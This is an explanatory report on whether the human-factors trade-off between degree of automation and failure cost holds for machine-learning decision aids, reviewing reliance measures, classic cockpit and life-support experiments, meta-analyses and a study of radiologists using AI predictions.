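# Do degree-of-automation trade-offs hold for machine-learning decision support?

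## What is the degree-of-automation trade-off, and what would count as replicating it?

The degree-of-automation trade-off is a hypothesis from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. The hypothesis is that as a machine takes over more of a task, the person and machine perform better together while the machine works, but the person performs worse when it fails. Researchers developed the idea mostly with aircraft, process plants and other equipment that an operator supervises.

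Designers of machine-learning decision support face the same choice. A program trained on past cases processes a medical image, a social-media post or a forecasting question, and a person uses its output to make a decision. The designer can have the program show evidence, name an answer, recommend an action, or act alone. If the trade-off carries over from cockpits to these programs, a recommendation helps more than evidence when the program works and does more harm when it fails. If it does not carry over, designers who withhold the answer for safety may be giving up accuracy without making decisions any safer.

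### Stages, levels and degree

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into four stages. Information acquisition means gathering and filtering raw data. Information analysis means combining the data into an assessment of the situation. Action selection means choosing what to do, and action implementation means doing it. For example, hospital software could flag an abnormal reading, combine the patient's symptoms into a diagnosis, recommend a drug, and run the infusion pump that delivers it.

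Within a stage, the machine can do more or less of the work, and researchers call this the level of automation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reprints a well-known ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it lists all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes in time. From level 7 upwards it acts first, and the levels differ only in whether it informs anyone. The scale suits action selection best, but the other stages have levels too. For example, software can analyse a blood test by drawing a trend line or, at a higher level, by printing a finished diagnosis.

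Degree of automation combines stage and level. One system has a higher degree than another if it automates the same stage at a higher level, a later stage at the same level, or more stages. This scale is ordinal, so it ranks systems without measuring how far apart they are, and it cannot rank some pairs. For example, software that analyses a case completely but suggests no action cannot be ranked against software that does no analysis but offers a short list of possible treatments, because the first has a higher level of automation and the second automates a later stage.

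One image model can sit at many points on this scale. Take a program that a hospital has trained on photographs of skin lesions:

| What the dermatologist gets | Stage | What the dermatologist still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Similar past cases with their outcomes | Information acquisition | Interpret the image, diagnose, choose a treatment |
| A heatmap over the suspicious area | Information acquisition, with some analysis | The same, with attention already directed |
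| "Melanoma: 30%" | Information analysis | Decide what 30% means for this patient |
| "Melanoma" | Information analysis at a high level | Accept or reject the diagnosis, choose a treatment |
| "Remove the lesion" | Action selection | Accept or reject the treatment |
| The program sorts the case as harmless and closes it | Action selection and implementation | Nothing |

The first three rows describe information automation, which gathers or interprets evidence and leaves the choice to the person. The last two describe decision automation, which recommends, selects or carries out a choice.

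Turning a probability into a recommendation requires a judgment about how bad each possible mistake is. Suppose that missing a melanoma is nine times as bad as removing a harmless lesion. Removal is then the better choice whenever the probability of melanoma exceeds 10%. A dermatologist who weighs the two mistakes differently will use another cut-off, and may reject the program's recommendation while agreeing with its probability. An aid that recommends actions can therefore be wrong for its user in one more way than an aid that only estimates probabilities.

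The fourth row, the bare class label, is hard to place because its role depends on the task. In a clinic, the label "melanoma" is a piece of analysis, since the dermatologist still has to choose a treatment. In an experiment where participants look at photographs and click "melanoma" or "harmless", the same label is the answer itself, which they can only approve or overrule. Likewise, a probability is analysis for a minister considering a policy, but a finished answer for a forecaster whose whole job is to submit one. A workable test is whether the person could complete the task by copying the output. If so, the output functions as decision automation in that task. Much of the machine-learning evidence comes from labelling tasks, so it bears more directly on recommended answers than on recommended treatments.

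Explanations complicate the ranking too. Adding an explanation to a recommendation does not lower the degree of automation, because the machine still gives the recommendation and now also displays some analysis. A clean comparison tests an explanation alone (explanation-only aiding) against the same explanation with an answer. Comparing an explanation alone with an answer alone changes two things at once, since the answer is added and the explanation is removed.

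Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, arrange AI decision aids along a similar spectrum. Near the bottom is a program that only asks people probing questions about their reasoning. Next come a program that lists evidence for and against several hypotheses without recommending any, a program that makes recommendations under human supervision, and full automation. They place the AI-after-human protocol, in which the person records a judgement before seeing the AI's output, in the same high tier as an ordinary recommendation, because the software still does a complete analysis that the person then has to make sense of. On that view, delaying the AI's output doesn't change the degree of automation.

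### The lumberjack claim

Wickens (2021), in a talk for NASA titled *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, described the trade-off as "The higher the tree, the harder it falls". Human-factors researchers call this the lumberjack analogy. It combines three predictions, each of which could be true without the others.

- Routine performance, meaning how well person and machine do together while the machine is right, rises with the degree of automation.
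- Failure cost, meaning how far performance falls below that of unaided people when the machine is wrong or stops, rises as well.
- People's awareness of the situation, or their skill at the task, declines.

Equipment already in service almost certainly improves routine performance, because an airline or a factory is unlikely to keep a machine that makes the work go worse. The improvement is less certain for a new machine-learning aid, which people may ignore. The predicted loss of awareness and skill would explain why a higher degree of automation leads to worse performance when the automation fails. Someone who has to choose the action must keep track of what is going on, while someone who only approves it can stop doing so, and then takes over slowly or badly (the out-of-the-loop problem).

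Most of the dispute is about how much harm an aid does when it fails. The lumberjack claim is that this harm grows with the degree of automation. It is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that bad advice can leave people worse off than no advice, which is only about having an aid at all. In a sharper version of the lumberjack claim, most of the extra harm comes at the step from information analysis to action selection, which is where a 2014 meta-analysis of human-factors experiments found it.

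Not all human-factors researchers accept the model, even in the settings it was developed for. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that models based on the stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions therefore diverge from real-life observations. They want research to move out of constrained, artificial situations. Their objection applies fairly strongly to online experiments in which volunteers label a few dozen items, so a clear result from such an experiment, for or against the trade-off, would not settle what happens in a hospital.

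### Two kinds of failure

"Failure" covers two different events. In the first, the program keeps running but gives wrong advice. The person may follow it, which researchers call a commission error. In the second, the program stops or its owner withdraws it, and the person has to do the task alone. The relevant measure is then return-to-manual performance.

Wrong advice tests whether people notice an error, often with no warning on the screen. Losing the automation is usually obvious, and it tests whether people can still do the work. After a year with a program that makes recommendations, a dermatologist might read photographs alone as well as ever but still accept most of the program's mistakes. A colleague might catch the mistakes but work slowly and uncertainly when the server is down. An experiment on wrong advice therefore cannot show that people have kept their skills, and an experiment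 on withdrawal cannot show whether they catch errors.

Some researchers would also count cases where the automation does what its designer intended but not what its user expected. Others object that this treats every operator misunderstanding as a fault of the machine. A treatment recommendation based on a different weighing of costs than the user expected is one such disputed case. Experiments with machine-learning aids mostly avoid the problem by using tasks with a known correct answer.

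### When a higher degree pays

The trade-off does not imply that a lower degree of automation is better. That depends on how often the aid is right. Let r be the aid's reliability, the share of cases on which it is right. Then

expected accuracy = r × (accuracy when the aid is right) + (1 − r) × (accuracy when the aid is wrong).

The figures below are invented and compare two versions of an aid, built on the same model, for one task. For simplicity, unaided people do equally well on both kinds of case.

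| | Aid is right | Aid is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 72% | 72% |
| Information only | 80% | 65% |
| Recommendation | 92% | 45% |

The figures follow the lumberjack pattern. The recommendation adds 20 points to unaided accuracy when it is right, against 8 for information only. Its failure cost is 27 points, against 7. To find where the two aids break even, set their expected accuracies equal:

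0.92r + 0.45(1 − r) = 0.80r + 0.65(1 − r)

This simplifies to 0.12r = 0.20(1 − r), so r = 0.20/0.32 = 62.5%. Above that reliability, the recommendation does better than information only. When the aid is right 90% of the time, the recommendation yields 87.3% and information only yields 78.5%. When the aid is right half the time, the recommendation yields 68.5% and information only yields 72.5%, which is barely better than no aid.

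So a recommendation can substantially improve average performance even when the trade-off fully holds. Average accuracy alone doesn't show how much performance drops when the recommendation is wrong, and it depends on how many wrong recommendations the experimenter chose to include.

The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a mistake made when the aid is wrong does five times the harm of one made when it is right, the break-even condition becomes 0.12r = 5 × 0.20(1 − r), and the recommendation needs a reliability above about 89%. The accuracies in the table may also change with r. People who have watched a program succeed for months tend to check it less, so its rare errors may do more harm than an experiment with frequent errors would suggest.

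### Why agreement with the AI is the wrong measure

Research on machine-learning aids developed its own vocabulary, centred on reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experimental papers that measure it. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice and act accordingly. Overreliance can occur only when the aid fails by giving wrong advice, because a person whose aid has stopped has no advice to accept.

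Eight of the 22 papers report how often people agreed with the AI, and eight report how often they switched to its answer. Neither rate measures whether the reliance was appropriate. For example, if an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, two people could each agree with it 80 times and get different results. One could accept all 80 correct answers and reject all 20 wrong ones, getting every case right. The other could accept 60 correct answers and all 20 wrong ones, getting 60 cases right.

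Agreement with the AI also doesn't show whether the AI influenced the person. The most common scoring rule counts it as overreliance when a person gives the same wrong answer as the AI, even if they would have given that answer anyway. A stricter rule, which Raees and Papangelis find in ten of the papers, counts only cases where the person's first judgement differed from the AI's. It measures how often people whose first answer was wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people whose first answer was right rejected wrong advice.

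Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the underlying standard, "accept when right, reject when wrong", because nobody knows at the moment of decision whether the AI is right. If an AI has a 90% chance of being right on a case and the person has a 60% chance, following the AI is the sensible choice even if it turns out to be wrong. The usual standard also leads to contradictions. Teams of people and AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow it too little, but counting their errors shows that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they follow it too much.

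Their alternative defines reliance as a probability, computed only over cases of disagreement:

γ = Pr(the final decision is the AI's | the AI's answer differs from the person's own)

They then compare γ with the value for an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and always picks the answer more likely to give a good result. People over-rely if their γ is higher than the ideal one and under-rely if it is lower. Poor results can come from following the AI too often or too seldom overall (reliance loss), or from following it the right number of times but on the wrong cases (discrimination loss).

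The distinction changes how to interpret an experiment. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an online study by Bansal and colleagues, who had made the AI about as accurate as the participants at answering law-school admission questions. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but nearly all of their loss in performance came from choosing the wrong cases in which to follow it. The size of that loss is uncertain because the main calculation lets the ideal decision-maker fit the recorded data perfectly, although a coarser calculation led to the same conclusions.

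Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. A team that beats unaided people but falls short of the AI has not reached it. The lumberjack effect instead concerns how much worse aided people do than unaided people when the AI fails, and that loss can be large or small whether or not the team beats the AI.

### The comparison a replication needs

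A test of the trade-off has to vary the degree of automation, and much of the research on explainable AI does not. Ziadeh and Knoche discuss a group of studies in which the software finished the analysis and users only had to agree or disagree with its recommendation. All of those systems were at levels 4 and 5 of the ten-level scale. Such studies can compare explanations, but they have no condition with a lower degree of automation.

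A replication needs at least three groups of people working on the same cases: one unaided, one given only information, and one given a recommendation from the same underlying model. The experimenter scores the cases the model gets right separately from those it gets wrong, and uses the same split for the information-only group, even though that group never sees the model's answer. The trade-off replicates if the recommendation group beats the information group when the model is right, and falls further below the unaided group than the information group does when the model is wrong. If both aided groups fall equally far below the unaided group, the model's errors do harm, but the degree of automation makes no difference to that harm. If the recommendation group does better than the information group when the model is right and loses nothing extra when it is wrong, the lumberjack claim fails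 for that task.

The unaided group's scores should also be split by whether the aid was right or wrong, because photographs that mislead a model may also be hard for people. In the invented example, the recommendation group scored 45% when the aid was wrong, 27 points below the unaided group's overall 72%. If the unaided group had scored only 50% on those same photographs, the loss from the aid's failure would have been 5 points.

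A person's own first answer is a poor substitute for an unaided group, because asking for it may change how the person treats the advice. Some designers ask for a first answer to produce that change. In 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave a first answer before seeing the advice, as the stricter scoring requires. Twenty of the 22 also tested novices rather than experts or experienced AI users, so there is little evidence on trained professionals.

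A study also needs enough cases in which the aid is wrong to measure how people perform on them. A participant who judges 20 items with a 90% reliable aid sees two errors. An experimenter can add more, but participants may then learn to distrust the aid, so the results mean little unless the paper reports the reliability that people experienced. To test the effect of losing the automation, the experimenter also has to remove the aid after a period of use and compare each aided group with people who practised alone for the same period.

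## What did the original decision-aid experiments find?

Most of the early evidence that recommendations are riskier than information came from three experiments. In air-defence, aircraft-icing and battlefield tasks, researchers gave people either status information or a recommendation, and made the aid wrong some of the time. A fourth experiment, with a simulated life-support system, found no difference between the two kinds of aid in how often people followed wrong advice. The 2014 meta-analysis pooled these four experiments with 14 others.

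### Status displays and recommendations

Crocoll and Coury published the air-defence experiment in 1990. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes how participants had to identify and engage targets with the help of an imperfect aid. The aid either reported a target's status, leaving participants to decide for themselves, or recommended an identification. Its errors did more harm when it made recommendations. The design is close to a modern labelling experiment, because the aid recommends an answer to the same question that participants have to decide.

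Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested 27 professional pilots in three groups of nine. The pilots flew 20 simulated approaches and ran into icing. One group had no aid, and another had a status display showing whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane. The third had a command display, which also showed what to do about the ice. Both displays improved the pilots' handling of the ice when the displays were accurate. When the displays were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid. This loss was larger with the command display, and also when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

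The lumberjack claim predicts this result, which comes from a design that includes an unaided group. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) add, in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, that most of the loss came from pilots who followed the display even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

The display imitated a system engineers were then developing. In *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) explain that existing sensors mostly detected ice and could not show the crew how it affected the aircraft. Their planned system would use flight data to estimate changes in performance and control, and neural networks were one of the methods they tried for this. The system could plausibly make the kind of mistake the pilots faced. In simulations, for example, the downdraft in some long atmospheric waves slowed the aircraft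 much as ice would. The full system would also have automatically switched on the ice protection and restricted the aircraft's manoeuvres, which is a higher degree of automation than either display in the experiment.

In a 2007 battlefield experiment, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman varied the degree of automation more finely. Participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. The information aid listed possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units. Of the three aids that counted as decision automation, one ranked every pairing, one showed the top three, and one named only the best. The researchers set the decision aids to be right either 80% or 60% of the time.

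Correct advice made decisions more accurate, and the benefit grew from the information aid through to the aid that gave a single best choice. Correct decision advice also made people faster. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report that wrong advice sharply reduced accuracy under all three forms of decision automation, and they report no such fall with the information aid. Manzey and colleagues report more cautiously that wrong advice reduced accuracy, most of all when the aid gave a specific recommendation. One of the experimenters co-wrote the first account in support of a design rule he had helped to propose, so the more cautious version seems safer to rely on.

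The contrast was clearest when the aid was right 80% of the time and weaker at 60%. This fits the previous section's caution that people may check a reliable aid less, making its rare errors more harmful.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo offer two reasons why information does less damage. People who get only information still have to think about what each option is worth, and they can still see the raw data. A third reason may be that an unranked list of distances contains fewer claims that could be wrong than a ranked one. The status display for pilots, however, could show the wrong kind of icing, which may be why it, too, left them worse off than no aid.

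### The life-support experiment

Manzey and colleagues tried to separate the stages more carefully. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students, in four groups of 14, ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system normally regulated itself, but nine kinds of fault could occur in the oxygen or nitrogen supply. After an alarm, the student had to find the cause, send the right repair order, and control the affected subsystem by hand during the one-minute repair. Students also had to record carbon dioxide readings every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

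One group worked without help. The other three groups each had an aid, and all three aids displayed the same diagnosis. The first displayed only the diagnosis, the second also listed the actions required, and the third carried out those actions once the operator confirmed them.

The students trained for one session and returned on a second day for five 40-minute blocks, each with six comparable faults. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks. The aids ran in blocks two to four and gave 18 correct diagnoses, then misdiagnosed an extra fault at the end of block four. This let the researchers test the effects of both wrong advice and losing the aid. They had told participants that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and warned them to check it.

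| Group | Time to identify a fault, aid right | Time oxygen was out of range, aid right | Wrong diagnosis of the extra fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | – | 1 of 14 (7.1%) |
| Diagnosis only | 28.3 s | 142.5 s | 6 of 14 (42.9%) |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 28.5 s | 137.6 s | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Diagnosis and automatic repair | 20.9 s | 103.1 s | 5 of 14 (35.7%) |

When the aids were correct, all three aided groups diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, compared with about 91% in the unaided group. Adding a list of actions to the diagnosis made almost no difference to speed, but speed improved with the aid that carried out the actions itself.

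The wrong diagnosis misled 18 of the 42 aided participants, and the share did not rise with the degree of automation. The scored error was sending a repair order that matched the false diagnosis, which every aided group had seen. By the copying test from the previous section, all three aids had supplied the answer to the scored part of the task, and the extra automation concerned later steps. So although the result seems to contradict Sarter and Schroeder, the experiment provides little information about whether evidence is safer than an answer. It is more informative about whether the amount of automation after the answer matters.

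Groups of 14 are also too small to settle even that. Six people in the diagnosis-only group made the error, so a standard significance test (Fisher's exact test) would have detected a difference only if at least 12 of the 14 people with the list of actions had made it too. The error rate was 7 percentage points higher with the list, with a 95% confidence interval from about 27 points lower to 39 points higher. An experiment with one wrong diagnosis per person would need about 95 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 43% to 63%.

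The experiment does show that having an aid mattered. There were 18 errors among 42 aided people and one among 14 unaided people, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.02 on the same test). But the size of the effect probably depends heavily on circumstances. In two earlier experiments with a similar task and aid, summarised by Manzey and colleagues, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Participants relied on the aid more if they had never seen it fail in training.

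Click records show that 11 of the 18 participants who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The paper calls this looking but not seeing. The other seven had skipped part of the check. Participants who caught the error slowed down and spent longer on each reading once the diagnosis was false, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. The two groups had shown no difference in the earlier blocks.

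This doesn't fit well with the idea that automation does harm mainly because people stop checking. The group with automatic repair spent less time on verification than the diagnosis-only group, and it skipped more checking steps on the hardest faults, where a full check meant intervening in the system as well as reading it. Yet it made the fewest commission errors, although the numbers are too small for the ordering to mean anything. An interface that makes people open the evidence would have helped at most the seven who had not opened it.

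When the aids were removed in the last block, the groups did not differ in how many faults they diagnosed correctly. The only disadvantage appeared in how well they kept the oxygen in range. People who had used automatic repair had become slightly worse at this since the first block, while people who had used either of the two less automated aids had improved, presumably through practice. The researchers tested this difference by combining the two less automated groups and comparing them with the automatic-repair group, and they describe the evidence as weak. An earlier experiment with essentially the same task had found the reverse. People did better after a breakdown if their aid had acted by itself unless vetoed, apparently because they had spent more time cross-checking it. That comparison is hard to interpret because the two aids put people under different time pressure.

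### Pooling the experiments

Uneven results like these are a reason to pool experiments. The 2014 meta-analysis covered 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of them had reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment twice, first by degree of automation, with unaided work lowest, and then by performance. They gave two conditions the same performance rank if the difference between them was not significant.

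Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It counts the pairs of conditions that the two rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D). One version, which allows for ties, is

τ = (C − D) / √((n − t₁)(n − t₂)),

where n is the number of pairs, and t₁ and t₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in the first and second rankings. It runs from −1 to +1.

For example, the life-support experiment compared three aids, which make three pairs. Once the aids were no longer available, the groups that had used the two less automated aids were tied, and the group that had used the most automated aid did worse than either. That gives (0 − 2)/√(3 × 2) = −0.82, which is the value in the meta-analysis. For performance while the aids were right, the unaided group counts as a fourth condition. Five of the six pairs then go in the predicted direction and one is tied,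 which gives +0.91, but this partly reflects the benefit of having any aid at all.

The researchers averaged the taus across experiments and tested whether each average differed from zero in the predicted direction.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | <.001 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | .031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .049 |
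| Subjective workload | 12 | −.24 | .056 |

The evidence for the routine benefit is solid, but the evidence for the costs is weaker. Of the nine experiments on return-to-manual performance, five show a decline with higher degrees of automation, three show essentially no change, and one shows an improvement. A two-tailed test, which allows for an effect in either direction, would give a p-value of about .06. For situation awareness, five experiments show a decline, four show no relation, and two show an improvement. The meta-analysis concludes that the data confirm the lumberjack hypothesis "fairly conclusively", which seems too strong for the predicted costs when automation fails.

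Ranks also discard the size of differences. A trivial difference and a disastrous one receive the same score if both are statistically significant, and a large difference in a small experiment counts as a tie if it is not. The researchers acknowledge that counting such differences as ties probably makes the average effects look weaker than they are. Each experiment has the same weight whatever its size. Because tau measures only order, a designer cannot use these numbers to estimate how many more mistakes to expect.

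The meta-analysis also has a less obvious problem in that it measured failure performance only after complete breakdowns, when people had to do the task by hand. It counted commission errors as signs of poor situation awareness, on the reasoning that someone who follows wrong advice has not realised that the machine made a mistake. The life-support experiment therefore appears in the situation-awareness column. Although that experiment found no difference between aids in commission errors, the column shows a clear decline of −.71, presumably because other measures of checking did fall.

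The best-known summary of the trade-off has no entries for return-to-manual performance or situation awareness from the three experiments on status and recommendations. It includes their results in the routine benefit, and those of Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman in the workload measures too. But its averages leave out what happened when the aids gave wrong advice, which is the best-known evidence that wrong recommendations do more harm than wrong information.

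### The critical boundary

The claim that most of the extra harm comes at the step from information analysis to action selection rests on the six of the 18 experiments that tested aids on both sides of that step. Across those six, the average tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance. The researchers explain this by combining the loss of awareness described earlier with a finding from memory research that people remember better what they have produced themselves.

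The −.90 comes from only two of the six experiments. The published table gives return-to-manual values of −.82 for the life-support experiment and −1 for a 2011 experiment by the same three researchers, but none for the other four, which include all three on status and recommendations. The mean of the two values is −.91, which matches the reported figure apart from rounding. The six routine values average .74, not the reported .68. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but both averages are positive. When the two experiments are left out of the full set of nine, the average weakens from −.34 to −.17.

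Even these two experiments give only weak support for the supposed boundary. In the life-support experiment, people who had received only a diagnosis tied after the breakdown with those who had also received recommended actions. The loss appeared with the aid that carried out the actions, one step beyond the boundary. Tau doesn't show where the loss began, since it would also have been −.82 if the loss had appeared at action selection and stayed level after that. The 2011 experiment tested sleep-deprived operators and compared only two aids, so its tau could only be −1, 0 or +1.

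The researchers also found the boundary through an exploratory search. They had looked at training, expertise, the number of simultaneous tasks and display design, found nothing, and reported the one distinction that seemed to matter. The distinction may still be real, and Sarter and Schroeder's results with pilots give it some support when the advice is wrong. But the −.90 is very weak evidence that it holds for people taking over after a breakdown.

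Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that the trade-off is weak or absent in complex plants run by trained crews, and their doubt is hard to dismiss on this evidence. Only three of the 18 experiments tested experts, and the one with air-traffic controllers found that the degree of automation had no effect on any of the measures. The meta-analysis reports that expertise made no difference, but it was unlikely to detect a difference with just three experiments on experts.

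### What there is to replicate

Which earlier results a study of a machine-learning aid should be compared with depends on the type of failure it tests. Most of these studies show people wrong advice while the program keeps running, as did Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, so those are the results to compare them with. The rank correlations of −.34 and −.90 are not a suitable benchmark for such studies because they describe people whose aid has stopped working altogether.

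The older experiments also separated information from decisions at different points. The pilots' status display and the lowest life-support aid both gave a finished diagnosis, and the higher aids added an action. In a pure labelling task, the diagnosis is the final answer, so the nearest precedents are the air-defence and battlefield aids, which either described the options or picked one. A machine-learning study that finds no difference between a label and a label with a suggested treatment would be consistent with the life-support experiment, but it would not show whether people are safer when they see the evidence without a label.

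## How much does machine-learning advice improve decisions on average?

People usually make better decisions with machine-learning advice than without it, but when the AI is more accurate than they are, they usually do worse than it would alone. The same aid can produce both results. In the invented example from the first section, unaided people got 72% of cases right, and recommendations from an AI that was right 90% of the time raised this to 87.3%. That is 15.3 percentage points better than working without the AI and 2.7 points worse than following its recommendation every time.

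Most of the pooled evidence consists of averages like these. They combine cases in which the advice was right with cases in which it was wrong, so they don't measure routine performance alone.

### Pooled results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well the two did together. In October 2026 the same researchers released *AutoAnalysis*, which covered only generative AI and pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers.

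Both analyses use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

| Comparison | Experiments from 2020–2023 | Generative AI, to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aided people against unaided people | +0.64 (95% CI 0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Aided people against the better of person and AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

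If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.64 means that the average aided person did better than about 74% of unaided people. But in both periods, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, so there was no complementary performance.

The newer analysis has some weaknesses. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Small experiments reported larger gains over unaided people than big ones did, which may mean that some small experiments with disappointing results were never published. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes include a score for the AI alone, so the two figures in the right-hand column come largely from different experiments. The analysis also leaves out simple predictive models, so the older figures are still the relevant ones for many image classifiers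 and risk scores.

The averages also hide a lot of variation, and in the older experiments much of it depended on who was better alone. When the AI was better, aided people beat unaided people by 0.74 but fell 0.54 short of the AI. When people were better, the combination beat them by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

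| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but there may also be a simpler reason. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision. Someone who is better than the AI can keep their own answer by default and gain from an occasional correction, while someone who is worse has to give up many of their own answers just to match it.

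The results also depended on the kind of task. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did 0.27 worse than the better of the two. In creation tasks, such as writing a text, it did 0.19 better, but with only 34 effect sizes the confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48, so this gain is not statistically significant. The difference between the two kinds of task is significant. Diagnosis, content review and most forecasting questions resemble the decision tasks.

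Unaided work, advice and full automation are three increasing degrees of automation. In the older experiments, average performance rose with each degree when the AI alone outperformed people alone, but was highest with advice when people alone outperformed the AI. Neither analysis separates aids that show evidence from aids that recommend an answer, so designers can't use either to determine whether the recommendation itself adds any benefit.

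### Radiologists and a more accurate AI

In the experiments where the AI was better, people could have matched it by copying its answers. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tried to find out why professionals fall short of this. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both.

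The AI gave a probability for each abnormality, based on the X-ray alone. Radiologists reported their own probability for each and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They could therefore have copied the AI's probabilities. The researchers scored the reports against the pooled judgement of five chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' reports about 18% closer to the AI's but did not significantly improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The specialists who set the standard for judging accuracy had also seen the clinical history, which may have favoured radiologists who had it, but the results held under several other ways of setting the standard.

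The AI's predictions did not help radiologists on average because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists did better when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and worse when its prediction was in the middle of the range. More information should not make an ideal reasoner worse on average, so the researchers fitted a model of how radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own reading.

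The model works with odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. It also needs a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common a given AI prediction is among patients with the condition than among patients without it. In simplified notation,

log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds before seeing it).

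An ideal reasoner sets both b and d to 1 and calculates the likelihood ratio only among patients whose X-rays gave the same impression as the current patient's. This restriction matters because the AI's prediction is based on the same image the radiologist saw, so part of it repeats what the radiologist already knows.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow on a scan puts the probability at 40%. The AI also gives 40%, because of the same shadow. If the AI's prediction is based on nothing else, the radiologist should stay at 40%. Relative to the 10% base rate, a prediction of 40% multiplies the odds by six, from 1:9 to 2:3. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence multiplies their own odds of 2:3 by six and gets 4:1, or 80%.

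In the best-fitting version of the model, radiologists make this mistake and also give the AI too little weight. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.87 for d. With those weights, the radiologist in the example goes from 40% to about 53%. Underweighting the AI reduces the error from counting the shadow twice. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more, without teaching them that its evidence overlaps with theirs, could therefore make some of their judgements worse.

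Underweighting cannot explain the losses by itself. Someone who reacts too weakly to good evidence still moves in the right direction, so any change the AI causes in their decision is an improvement. But someone who misjudges how much the AI's evidence overlaps with their own can move in the wrong direction. For example, an AI prediction of 40% may be unusually low for an X-ray with that kind of shadow, which makes it evidence against the condition, but a radiologist who misses this may raise their estimate.

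Agarwal and colleagues used the model to sort radiologists' assessments by what the AI's prediction should do to them:

| What the model implies | Share of assessments | Observed change in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 24.7% | −0.111 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 53.8% | +0.033 |
| Wrong direction | 21.5% | +0.043 |

Errors range from 0 to 1. Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to almost exactly zero, which matches the lack of an average benefit. The model predicts the size of the effects less well. In the first row, it predicts an improvement of 0.030, about a quarter of the actual improvement. The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, which relies on the 68 radiologists who read the same cases with and without the AI. They conclude that most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist working without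 it.

### Recruiters and effort

Radiologists took about 4% longer per patient when they had the AI, so it did not save them effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua proposes nearly the opposite problem, in which people follow a good AI because checking it no longer seems worthwhile.

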